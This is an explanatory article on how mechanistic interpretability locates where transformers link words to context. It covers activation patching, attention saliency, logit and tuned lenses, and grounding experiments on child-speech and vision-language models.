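# Locating where transformers link words to their context: causal tracing, attention heads, and what a location proves

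## What it means to locate grounding inside a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks, including how a language model connects a word to the thing it stands for. For example, a model might receive a short description of a scene in which a child painted a picture of a horse, followed by the start of a remark by the same child, "my favorite animal is the". Dozens of animals would fit the remark on its own, but the scene favours "horse". If the model reliably picks "horse", some part of the network must have carried the word from the description to the end of the remark, and locating grounding means finding that part.

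Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, used this prompt on a small model trained from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children. They identified one of its attention heads, head 8 of layer 7, as the carrier. What that claim means depends on the model's design. The model is a transformer, the same general design that underlies ChatGPT and Claude.

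### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. A word usually has the same number wherever it occurs. Wu and colleagues gave every word two numbers, one for when it appears in scene descriptions (an environmental token) and another for when it appears in speech (a linguistic token). Before training, the "horse" of the scene therefore has no more in common with the "horse" of the child's remark than with "spoon". If the two shared a token, the model could complete the sentence by repeating something already in its input, so separate tokens force it to learn from the training text that they belong together.

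The network turns every token into a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The model with the horse prompt has twelve. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the picture of this process that most later work adopts. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from the stream and adds its own result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

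$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$, Attn is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, MLP is the output of its feed-forward part, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention output is added. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position, in this case that of "the", into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

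Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one component's contribution and let the rest of the run proceed. But whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so a trace of "horse" can remain at a position through many layers that don't use it.

### Attention heads and feed-forward layers

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. At position $t$, a head adds the following to the stream:

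$$\Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{t' \le t} A_{t,t'}\, W_V\, h_{t'}$$

The attention weight $A_{t,t'}$ is the share of position $t$'s attention that goes to position $t'$, and the shares add up to one. The head computes them by comparing a query vector from position $t$ with a key vector from each position up to and including $t$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head takes from those positions and how it writes the result. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it copies. A head at "the" could place nearly all its weight on the painted horse and copy only the fact that a noun is there.

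Feed-forward layers (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) process each position separately. According to Barez and colleagues, these layers often transform features or retrieve stored facts, while attention moves information between positions.

Attention is therefore the only way for "horse" to reach "the". Elhage and colleagues illustrate the limit with a model that has no layers. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so the best it can learn is which words tend to follow "the". Showing that attention heads carry the scene to the answer would thus not be a discovery. The architecture leaves open how many heads take part, at what depth, and whether they do it in one step. A single head might copy "horse" straight to "the". Or an early head might copy it to "animal", a feed-forward layer might rework it there, and a later head might copy the result to "the".

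### Images as tokens

A vision-language model adds a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each, and a small connecting network usually converts these vectors to the width of the residual stream. The language model then processes them as additional positions in the sequence. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a connecting network that compresses each 2×2 block of visual features into one token. In their image experiments, Wu and colleagues fed the patch vectors in directly, without a connecting network. They used DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, so the vectors could not carry information learned from language.

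A horse in an image is harder to follow than the word "horse" because it has no entry in the vocabulary and spreads over many patches. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the patches inside a box around the object as its environmental tokens. Some recent models also add image information at more than one layer. Qwen3-VL, following a design called DeepStack, takes features from three levels of its vision encoder and adds them to the streams in the first three layers of the language model. Image information at layer 3 of such a model may therefore not have come from the input.

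### What counts as grounding

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols could mean anything to the system that manipulates them if each one leads only to other symbols, as in a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese.

The experiments use a narrower definition, under which a model grounds a word if the matching environmental token makes the word more probable than a mismatched one does. If researchers replace the painted horse with a painted spoon, keep every other token, and find that "horse" becomes less likely after "my favorite animal is the", the model was using the scene. This definition does not require the model to perceive anything, and in the version with child speech even the scene consists of words. But it gives researchers a number they can track while they alter the network.

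### Reading, watching and intervening

One way to look for the link is to train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the vector at some layer whether the scene contained a horse. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that layer, though the model may not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which a model refuses some requests. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's state shows that refusal can be decoded there, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that influences both the state and the refusal.

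*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) examines models that infer a task from examples in the prompt. Probes identified the task with 100% accuracy, yet transplanting the state at a single position transferred the task 0% of the time. Transfer required transplanting the states at nearly all the positions together. The information therefore affected the output, but no single position where a probe could find it determined the answer on its own.

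Researchers can also measure directly how much of the attention weight at "the" falls on "horse". The weights leave out the effect of $W_V$ and $W_O$, so they don't show what the head copied. They also don't show whether any later layer used it. Researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output since at least 2019, as Barez and colleagues note in their history of the field.

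Probes and attention maps describe an undisturbed run, so they yield only correlations. To learn whether a component makes a difference, researchers have to change it and run the model again. In an ablation, they remove the component's output, for example by setting it to zero. In activation patching, they copy an internal state from one run into another, for example from the horse run into the spoon run to see whether this restores "horse". Joshi and colleagues explain the distinction using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, whose levels are association, intervention, and counterfactuals about a single case. Evidence at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next level up.

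Interventions can mislead too. A positive result shows only that a particular edit changed the output on the prompts tested, and editing a different component might have had as large an effect. The edit may also harm the model generally. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that deleting arbitrary directions in a model's internal state already hurts performance, so the loss from deleting chosen directions has to be compared with the loss from deleting equally many random ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a combined standard: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement for the supposed circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to examples not used in the search.

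### Necessity, sufficiency and use

A component is necessary if the model fails without it, sufficient if it alone can produce the answer, and in use if the model relies on it in an ordinary run. These properties don't always occur together, as a hospital's lighting shows. The lights normally run on mains power, but a generator takes over if the mains are cut, so the mains supply is in use but not necessary. The generator is sufficient because it can light the building without the mains, but it is not normally in use. The wiring is necessary but not sufficient, because it lights nothing without a source of power. An electrician who tested only by cutting one thing at a time would conclude that the hospital doesn't need the mains, and might wrongly infer that it doesn't use them.

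Even "alone", the generator still needs the wiring. Similarly, when researchers restore an attention head's output and recover the answer, they show that the head is sufficient given everything else that was working in that run.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which normally do little for a task but take over when researchers disable the head that usually performs it. The paper compares this to an OR gate. If two heads each carry "horse" to the answer, removing either one changes little, and a search that removes heads one at a time could miss both. With an AND gate, the answer needs two components at once, so removing either breaks it and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Removal tests whether a component is necessary and restoration tests whether it is sufficient, so the two tests can disagree even when neither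 is in error. Backup heads compensate only in part, by about 70% in one measurement the paper cites, and the original head can usually still be detected.

Use is the hardest of these to establish, because every intervention changes the model's ordinary run. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, came close by giving models conflicting images. They studied models that receive the image at the input and again at deeper layers. They recoloured one object in a photograph, supplied the altered version at only one of the two places, and asked for the object's colour. In the original DeepStack model, supplying the altered image at the deeper layers changed 63% of the answers, while supplying it at the input changed 5%. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, supplying it at the input changed 65–74% of the answers, and supplying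 it at the deeper layers changed none.

Either entry alone is nearly sufficient for the original DeepStack model. On a separate set of questions about objects' attributes, its accuracy was 79.5% with both entries and stayed above 76% when Du and colleagues zeroed either one. When the two entries disagree, though, its answers about colour follow the deeper one. This is good evidence about which entry the model uses for colour, but it is indirect because both entries always receive the same picture outside the experiment.

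### From a coarse search to a claim about heads

The horse run and the spoon run differ in one token, so at the input the whole difference is at that token's position. At the output, only the vector at "the" affects the next word. Copying the state from the horse run into the spoon run at either end would restore "horse" by construction, so it would teach us nothing. Locating grounding means finding the depth at which the difference moves from one position to the other, and the heads that move it.

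Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches of the residual stream and then narrowing down. A full study of grounding can follow the same course. Researchers first build a test that isolates what the scene contributes to the prediction, then look for the layers where the prediction forms. They swap internal states between runs to see which ones change the output, and block attention between chosen positions to trace the route information takes. Next, they score individual heads and remove them. They leave interpretation until these steps have produced definite results.

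Wu and colleagues claim that attention heads in the middle layers, which they call aggregate heads, carry information from the environmental token to the position that predicts the matching word. The architecture would equally allow this transfer to happen in the first layers, or a little at every depth through dozens of heads. The claim could therefore be false, and it could hold for a twelve-layer model of child speech but fail for a vision-language model with billions of parameters.

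## Measuring whether a model uses context to choose a word

Searching for the heads that carry "horse" from the scene to the answer makes sense only if the scene changes the answer. If the model gave "horse" the same probability with a spoon in the description, there would be no transfer to locate. The search could still appear to find one, because researchers often express an internal effect as a share of the difference between two runs. Random variation of half a percentage point hardly matters when the scene raises the probability of "horse" by 40 points, but it can look like a full recovery of the effect when the increase is only half a point. Wu and colleagues therefore tested what their models predict before they looked inside them.

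### The test on child-directed speech

Wu and colleagues took their training text from CHILDES, the Child Language Data Exchange System, an archive of transcribed conversations between children and adults. The transcripts include notes on what is happening, such as a child running to a toy box or a dog barking. The researchers turned the notes into environmental tokens and the speech into linguistic tokens. Ma, one of the lead authors, also wrote an open-notebook account of the project, *How We Did This Curiosity-Driven Research?* (2025), which includes results that the paper leaves out. In one of Ma's examples, the note about the painted horse comes after the child's remark in the transcript but before it in the training text. The order matters because the model predicts each token only from earlier ones.

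Wu and colleagues picked 100 nouns from a standard inventory of young children's vocabulary, each occurring at least 100 times in the scene notes and at least 100 times in speech. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to generate ten templates for each noun, each a short pair of sentences, and people checked them. In one template for "book", the scene is that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers measured the probability that the model gives to the spoken "book" as the next token. They then replaced "book" in the scene with each of the other 99 nouns, such as "toy", and measured the probability of the spoken "book" again. One round of testing therefore uses 1,000 matched prompts and 99,000 mismatched ones.

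Many tests of language models keep the text fixed and compare two completions, such as "The answer is X" and "The answer is Y" in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026). In such a test, a model may prefer X merely because X is the more common word. Wu and colleagues instead keep the predicted word fixed and change the scene, so the word's general frequency is the same in both cases.

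Ma describes two faults in their first templates. One template ended in "I love reading", and "reading" suggests a book whatever the scene contains. The environmental token also came at the start of the prompt. Language models tend to attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is, so a head that attended to "book" there might have been responding only to its position. The final templates place the environmental token later and end in words that fit almost any noun.

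### Surprisal and grounding information gain

The test measures predictions in surprisal. For a word $w$ in a context $c$, and a model with parameters $\theta$,

$$s_\theta(w \mid c) = -\log P_\theta(w \mid c)$$

Surprisal is zero when the model gives a word a probability of 1, and it rises as the probability falls. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms.

The grounding information gain of a noun $v$ is the average drop in its surprisal when the matching environmental token takes the place of a mismatched one:

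$$G_\theta(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{u \neq v}\Big[s_\theta\big(v_{\mathrm{LAN}} \mid c_n(u_{\mathrm{ENV}})\big) - s_\theta\big(v_{\mathrm{LAN}} \mid c_n(v_{\mathrm{ENV}})\big)\Big]$$

Here $c_n(u_{\mathrm{ENV}})$ is the $n$-th template with the noun $u$ in the scene, $N$ is 10 and $M$ is 99. The gain for the whole model is the mean over the 100 nouns.

In an invented example, the model gives the spoken word "book" a probability of 0.20 when the scene has a book and 0.02 when it has a toy. The surprisals are 1.61 and 3.91 nats. The gain for this pair is the difference, $\ln(0.20/0.02) = \ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats.

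Because the gain depends only on the ratio, probabilities of 0.0020 and 0.0002 would give the same 2.3 nats. A large gain therefore doesn't mean the model would output "book".

A gain can also arise in two ways, since the book in the scene may raise the probability of "book", or the toy may lower it by making "toy" more likely. Suppose the model gives "book" a probability of 0.03 with no scene. Then 1.9 of the 2.3 nats come from the book and 0.4 from the toy. Wu and colleagues' formula doesn't include a no-scene condition, so it can't separate the two effects.

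### Results over the course of training

Wu and colleagues trained three kinds of model from random starting weights: Transformers with 4, 12 or 18 layers, Mamba-2 models with 4 or 12 layers, and a 4-layer LSTM (long short-term memory network). Mamba-2 is a state-space model, a newer design that reads a sequence in order and keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of attending to all earlier tokens. The LSTM is an older design that also keeps a fixed-size memory. The team ran every experiment with five random seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the order of the training text, and saved the models at 33 points over 20,000 training steps.

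Surprisal on the matched prompts fell steadily in the Transformers and Mamba-2, but surprisal on the mismatched prompts levelled off early at a high value, so the gap kept widening. The two curves stayed close together in the LSTM.

The probability of the right word rose during training but remained low. For the 12-layer Transformer, Wu and colleagues report an average surprisal of 9.34 at step 500 and 4.77 at step 20,000, before any intervention on its heads. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the right word rose from about 1 in 11,000 to about 1 in 120. A low probability is reasonable in a sentence like "I love this", which can continue in many ways. The experiment therefore measures how strongly the scene shifts a prediction, but gives little evidence of how often the model would name the object.

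Ma also reports two results that are not in the paper. Hybrid models, in which Mamba-2 layers replaced either layers 4 to 7 of a Transformer or every even-numbered layer, still showed a clear gap. For the second result, the researchers reversed the prompt so that the environmental token came after the spoken word. Surprisal rose during training in both conditions but stayed lower in the matching condition. Ma treats this as very weak evidence of a link that works in both directions.

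### Whether memorised pairs could explain the gain

The scene note "horse" and the spoken "horse" often appear close together in the training text. A model could memorize each pair, as it might learn that "salt" tends to appear near "pepper".

To test this, Wu and colleagues divided the training text into chunks of 512 tokens and counted, for each noun, the chunks that contain both of its tokens. At every checkpoint, they fitted a straight line that predicts a noun's gain from the logarithm of its count. R² is the share of the variation in gain between nouns that the line accounts for. In the Transformers and Mamba-2, R² rose sharply early in training and then fell, while the gain kept growing. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models first rely on co-occurrence and later on something richer. In the LSTM, R² kept rising but the gain barely increased.

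The falling R² excludes one simple account, in which a noun's gain stays proportional to the logarithm of its count throughout training, but it is a weak test against memorised pairs in general. If a pupil learns foreign words from flashcards, the number of viewings predicts the score well after a day, because the pupil knows best the cards that came up most often. After a month the pupil knows nearly all of them, and the remaining differences have other causes, such as spelling difficulty, so the number of viewings predicts little even though the pupil learned everything by rote. A model that memorised its pairs could produce the same rise and fall in R². Ma argues that R² should increase throughout if the gain simply comes from co-occurrence, but that holds only if the memorising never levels off. The count also ignores how far apart the two tokens are within a chunk, and a straight line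 can miss a curved relationship.

A better test is to remove the pairs from the training data. About a third of the CHILDES data consists of chunks in which a noun's two tokens occur together, and Ma describes retraining the 12-layer Transformer after removing various proportions of these chunks. The gap between match and mismatch was larger when more of them were kept, but a noticeable gap remained even when all were removed. Direct pairing within a chunk therefore contributes to the effect but can't fully explain it.

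An indirect association could remain. The painted horse and the spoken "horse" may each occur near "ride" and "barn" in different conversations, and a model can learn from this to associate them even if the two never appear together. That might count as a real mapping between the two tokens, or it might be much coarser if the model has learned only that animals in the scene make animal words likely in speech.

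The average gain doesn't show whether a model links "horse" to horses specifically or only to animals. Of the 99 alternatives to "horse" on Wu and colleagues' list, 13 are other animals and most of the rest are things like spoons and refrigerators. A model that knew only the category would predict "horse" no better with a horse in the scene than with a cow, but its average gain would still be positive because of the alternatives that aren't animals. The list also contains both "couch" and "sofa", and even a perfect model should show almost no gain for one against the other. Reporting the gain separately for alternatives from the same category would show how specific the link is.

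### What the comparison of architectures shows

In their abstract, Wu and colleagues describe attention heads that carry information about the scene to the word, then write that the phenomenon replicates in state-space models. For Mamba-2, they report only behavioural evidence, namely the gap in surprisal and the rise and fall of R². Their analyses of layers and heads, including the saliency and tuned-lens results that point to the middle layers, cover Transformers.

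Models can behave similarly while using different mechanisms, as Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small models on a recall task, in which a sequence such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" should continue with 3, the number that followed C before. Transformers reached 100% accuracy and Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2, about 90%. The researchers then swapped internal states to find where each model stored the link between letter and number. The Transformers first stored information about each letter at the position of its number, then used it in a later layer to look up the number. Most of the successful Mamba models did the whole task in one layer, without storing the link at the number's position. They relied on a short convolution, a small filter that mixes each token with the few before it, and failed at the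 task without it.

Mamba-2 may differ from Mamba here too, since *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which introduced Mamba-2, reports that it has much better recall than Mamba. Either way, the growing gain in Mamba-2 doesn't show whether any part of the model resembles an aggregate head.

The LSTM's failure is also hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues call it an architectural boundary and say it happens because an LSTM compresses the past into its state and can't look up an earlier token by its content. But Mamba-2 also compresses the past. Wu and colleagues removed one difference between the models by training the 4-layer Mamba-2 without residual connections, which the LSTM also lacked. Other differences remain, and in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) argue that comparing whole architectures can't identify which component is responsible. In their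 recall experiments, adding a short convolution raised accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

The LSTM's result could also depend on its training settings. Wu and colleagues list the same learning rate for the LSTM as for the Transformers, and a rate eight times as high for Mamba-2. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) reports that recurrent models succeed at recall only within a very narrow range of learning rates, while Transformers tolerate a much wider range. That study concerns newer designs such as Mamba, so it doesn't show that a better-tuned LSTM would pass. Until someone tries a range of settings, it is safer to conclude only that this LSTM, trained this way, did not use the scene.

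### Captions and images

Wu and colleagues repeated the test on Visual Dialog, a collection of photographs, each with a conversation in which one person asks about the picture and another answers. In the caption version, a written caption supplies the environmental tokens and the conversation supplies the linguistic ones. A test prompt has the scene "this is a book", a question such as "can you name this object", then a place for the answer. A 12-layer Transformer showed a clear gap, and the R² again peaked early and then declined.

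In the image version, patch vectors from DINOv2 replace the caption. The encoder was frozen, so its weights did not change while the language model learned from scratch. The researchers can't create a mismatch here by swapping one token, so they used Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, to redraw the region the object occupies (inpainting). A toy then appears where the book was, and the rest of the photograph stays the same.

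The pattern was the same, but the effect was smaller. After 300,000 training steps, average surprisal without intervention was 7.69, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 2,200. Ma adds that the matching image gave an advantage even when DINOv2 had random weights, although learning was much slower and had not fully converged after 200,000 steps. The language model can therefore learn some of the link from the patch vectors of an untrained vision model.

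Inpainting's main advantage is that it keeps the background constant. But only the mismatched images go through the generator, which may leave odd textures or edges in the redrawn region, so a rise in surprisal could come from these artifacts rather than the missing book. Researchers could check by having the generator redraw the book as another book, or redraw an equally large piece of background. If the model is responding to the object, neither edit should raise surprisal much.

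### Matched pairs for ready-made vision-language models

Researchers who study a finished model such as Qwen3-VL can't give its words separate tokens or control what it learned. Ma points out that many such models use image features from CLIP, an encoder trained on images and text, so the features already carry information from language. These models are therefore poorly suited to studying how grounding arises, but researchers can still use them to test whether the picture determines the word, provided the model can't get the answer from the prompt in some other way.

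The basic unit is a pair of images with one question and two different answers. With a horse in image $A$ and a cow in image $B$, the question $q$ might be "What animal is this?". A useful measure compares how far the model prefers "horse" to "cow" in each case:

$$D = \ln\frac{P(\text{horse} \mid A, q)}{P(\text{cow} \mid A, q)} - \ln\frac{P(\text{horse} \mid B, q)}{P(\text{cow} \mid B, q)}$$

A preference for "horse" that doesn't depend on the image appears in both terms and cancels. Suppose the model gives "horse" and "cow" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10 for the horse picture, and 0.30 and 0.25 for the cow picture. It answers "horse" both times, but $D$ is $\ln 5$, or about 1.6 nats. The image changes the probabilities, but not enough to overcome the model's preference for "horse".

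Accuracy is more informative when researchers count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. A model that ignores the image must give the same answer twice, so it can score 50% on single questions but scores zero on pairs.

The second requirement is a baseline without the image, which shows what the question alone contributes. The figures below are invented probabilities of the answer "horse", and the gain is the logarithm of the ratio of the first figure to the second.

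| What happens in the model | Horse picture | Cow picture | No picture | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It recognises the animal | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 3.7 |
| It ignores the picture | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0 |
| The question gives the answer away | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.1 |
| The background gives the answer away | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| "Horse" is its default, and the cow overrides it | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2.8 |

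If a question gives away its answer, as "What animal is the jockey riding?" does, a model will have high accuracy on horse pictures but almost no gain over its accuracy without a picture. Researchers who tested the model only with horse pictures would mistake this for excellent grounding. Testing it without a picture too lets them identify the question and discard it.

A leak in the background is harder to catch, because the run without a picture looks normal. It shows up when the two images share their surroundings, for instance when an editor replaces the horse in a stable with a cow and "horse" stays likely. With two unrelated photographs, a horse in a stable and a cow in a meadow, the same model could show a large gain from the backgrounds alone. It is therefore better to change as little as possible between the images, as Du and colleagues did when they recoloured a single object.

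In the last row the gain looks large, but nearly all of it comes from the cow picture. The horse picture adds almost nothing to what the model would have guessed anyway. Researchers who searched this pair for heads that carry "horse" might find heads that carry "cow".

In the baseline run, a model trained on pictures may react strangely to a blank one, and with no picture at all it may reply that it can't see anything. Either response could make the probability of "horse" low even if the question's wording hints at the answer, so it helps to try an unrelated photograph as well.

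The wording of the question also affects what a later search will find. "Is this a horse or a cow?" favors neither answer, so the model needs the picture to decide. But because both words appear in the question, the model may use the image only to select one and then copy it from the text. A search with this prompt could therefore locate heads that read the question rather than the image. An open question avoids this problem, as long as the two answers begin with different tokens. A pretrained model may split a long word into several tokens, and if two words share the first token, researchers can't tell them apart at the position where they measure.

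Many studies then keep only the pairs for which the model answers both versions correctly. This guarantees a difference large enough to trace, but what they locate describes the model when it succeeds and may not apply when it names an object that isn't there.

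## Finding the layers: attention saliency and layer-by-layer readouts

The language model in Qwen3-VL-8B has 1,152 attention heads across 36 layers (Gandikota and Bau, 2026, *Gaze Heads*). Testing each head on every prompt would take an enormous number of runs, so researchers usually narrow the search to a band of layers first. Two methods do this with little computation. Attention saliency estimates how much each link between two positions matters to the prediction, and a readout translates the model's intermediate state into a prediction after every layer. Both methods observe the run without changing it, so they only suggest where to intervene.

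### Attention saliency

An attention weight alone doesn't show whether the link affects the next word, so saliency multiplies it by a gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. For a single predicted word, the loss is the word's surprisal. In layer $\ell$, the link from position $t$ back to position $t'$ gets the score

$$I_\ell(t,t') = \Big|\sum_{h} A^{(h)}_{t,t'}\; g^{(h)}_{t,t'}\Big|$$

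The sum runs over the layer's heads. $A^{(h)}_{t,t'}$ is the attention weight of head $h$ on that link, and $g^{(h)}_{t,t'}$ is the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to that weight. The scores form a table with an entry for each pair of positions. In the horse prompt, the interesting entry is the one for "the" and "horse".

Wu and colleagues took the formula from *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which studied how models learn from examples in a prompt. A typical prompt contains a few film reviews, each followed by a label such as "Positive", and then a new review for the model to label. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, saliency was high from the review text to the labels in the early layers, and from the labels to the final position in the later ones. Wang and colleagues tested the early-layer result by blocking attention from the labels to the text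 before them. Blocking it in the first five layers changed the model's answers substantially, while blocking it in the last five, or for random other words instead of the labels, had little effect. Their evidence for the later-layer result is a correlation between the attention each label receives and the model's answer.

The product of weight and gradient estimates what would happen if the link disappeared:

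$$\mathcal{L}(A=0) \approx \mathcal{L}(A) - A\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}$$

If a weight is 0.4 and its gradient is −2, the product is −0.8, so removing the link should raise surprisal by about 0.8 nats. This first-order estimate assumes that the slope stays constant as the weight falls to zero. It can be badly wrong when two heads can compensate for each other, because both then get low scores even if removing them together would ruin the prediction.

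Contributions from different heads can also cancel. Suppose a second head in the same layer has a weight of 0.3 and a gradient of +2, so its product is +0.6. The formula adds the heads' products before it takes the absolute value, which gives 0.2. Taking absolute values first would give 1.4. The smaller figure is a fair estimate of the net effect of cutting the link in both heads, but it doesn't show that both heads are active. Wang and colleagues tried the other order and got "quite similar results", so cancellation was probably minor in their experiments, though it may not be in other models.

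The absolute value also removes the sign, so a layer that makes "horse" less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely.

Each entry also covers only one step. If information from "horse" reaches "the" through "animal", the entry linking "horse" directly to "the" may be near zero in every layer, and researchers would have to look at the entries for both steps to find the route.

Wu and colleagues computed the direct entry for their 12-layer Transformer, which is the saliency from the environmental token to the position that predicts the matching word. This saliency was weak early in training, then rose sharply and peaked in layers 7–9. In the image version, they measured saliency from the patches inside the object's box and got a similar map. These results count against the transfer happening in the first layers or being spread evenly over all twelve, at least for the direct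 route. They don't show whether the links in layers 7–9 help or hurt the prediction, because the score has no sign.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A transformer normally converts its residual stream into word probabilities only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion earlier:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Since the final stream is $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add, the lens shows what the model would predict if those layers added nothing.

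The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the method. In GPT-2, the readouts often moved from nonsense or shallow guesses in the early layers to a good guess around the middle, which the later layers refined. One prompt used the word "plasma" in a sentence and then repeated the sentence's opening, so that the model had to copy the word. The model copied it correctly, but "plasma" became readable only in the very last layers. The post's explanation is that the model kept some representation of the word in a form the lens couldn't read, and retrieved it late.

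The lens assumes that intermediate layers represent words in the same way as the last one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this assumption often fails. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favoured some words regardless of context, with a bias of 4 to 5 bits in most layers. On the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits.

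Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a translator for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ (unrelated to the attention weights above) corrects for differences in how the layers represent information, and the vector $b_\ell$ approximates what the later layers add on average. Training adjusts only the translators, not the model, to bring each layer's readout as close as possible to the model's full final distribution over words, even when the model is wrong. Matching the model's output matters because a probe trained on the correct answers could learn to solve the task itself.

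On one GPT-Neo-2.7B prompt, the tuned lens gave interpretable output before layer 21, but the logit lens did not. Both were applied to the same model, so the depth at which a prediction becomes readable depends partly on the readout method.

Because the translator is trained, it may pick up clues that happen to predict the final output but that the later layers ignore. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by finding the directions in the residual stream that the tuned lens relied on most, then erasing them from the model's state. In layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's influence on the lens closely tracked its influence on the model's output (rank correlation 0.89). This makes it less likely that the lens relies on irrelevant clues, but it doesn't show which layer produced the information.

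### What the readout adds in the small model

Wu and colleagues trained tuned lenses for their 12-layer Transformer and measured the surprisal of the correct word after each layer. The early layers predicted it poorly even after 20,000 training steps. At step 10,000, surprisal began to fall markedly from layer 7, where saliency also peaks. We would expect both results if heads in layers 7–9 copy "horse" to "the" in a form close to the output.

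The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the published readout covers matched prompts only. After "I love this", surprisal falls if the model brings in the book from the scene, but it also falls if the model merely works out that a noun should come next. Repeating the readout on mismatched prompts would separate the two. The difference between the curves would be a grounding information gain for each layer:

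$$G_\ell = s_\ell(\text{mismatched}) - s_\ell(\text{matched})$$

A general expectation of a noun lowers both terms about equally, so it cancels out. If $G_\ell$ also began to rise at layer 7, the readout would support the claim about grounding much more directly.

### How deep is "middle"?

Layer 7 is past the halfway point of a 12-layer model but near the start of a 48-layer one. To compare models, it helps to express a band of layers as a share of the whole stack, measured from the input of the band's first layer to the output of its last. In small models, it matters whether layers are numbered from zero or one. Layers 7–9 of 12 cover 50–75% of the depth when numbered from one, and 58–83% when numbered from zero.

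Two studies of larger models also place important changes in the middle layers. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to the image as it named each object in descriptions of 2,000 photographs, and applied the logit lens to the image tokens. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared how models represent the same content in different languages and media. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, for example, its intermediate states were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word.

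| Model and study | What happens in the band | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer Transformer, Wu and colleagues | Saliency from scene to word peaks | 7–9 of 12 | 50–75% or 58–83% |
| GPT2-XL, Wang and colleagues | "Deep" layers, where labels feed the answer | 25–48 of 48 | 50–100% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Jiang and colleagues | High attention to the image, image tokens unreadable | 5–18 of 0–31 | 16–59% |
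| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Jiang and colleagues | High attention to the image, image tokens readable | 19–26 of 0–31 | 59–84% |
| Llama-3, Wu, Yu and colleagues | English word closer than the Chinese one | about 17–31 of 32 | about 53–97% |

These papers use "middle" for different ranges of layers. Jiang and colleagues apply it to layers 5–26, more than two thirds of the model, while the layers that Wu and colleagues call middle would be deep by Wang and colleagues' definition. Most of the narrower bands lie between about half and four fifths of the way through the model. Gandikota and Bau's gaze heads, which track the part of an image that a model is describing, are also concentrated there, in layers 20–28 of 36. But Jiang and colleagues place the first, unreadable stage at layers 3–13 in Shikra and 3–14 in MiniGPT-4, before the halfway point of these 32-layer models.

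Relative depth is also a rough way to compare different kinds of input. An image has already passed through a vision encoder when it reaches the language model, whereas the word "horse" in a scene description arrives unprocessed. Half the depth of the language model is therefore a different share of the total processing in each case.

### Differences between tasks and readers

The depth can change with the task even within one model. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that in Llama-3 the Chinese word overtook its English translation only around layer 31. In sums, the model gave the numeral and the English number word similar probabilities until about layer 25, where the numeral became more probable.

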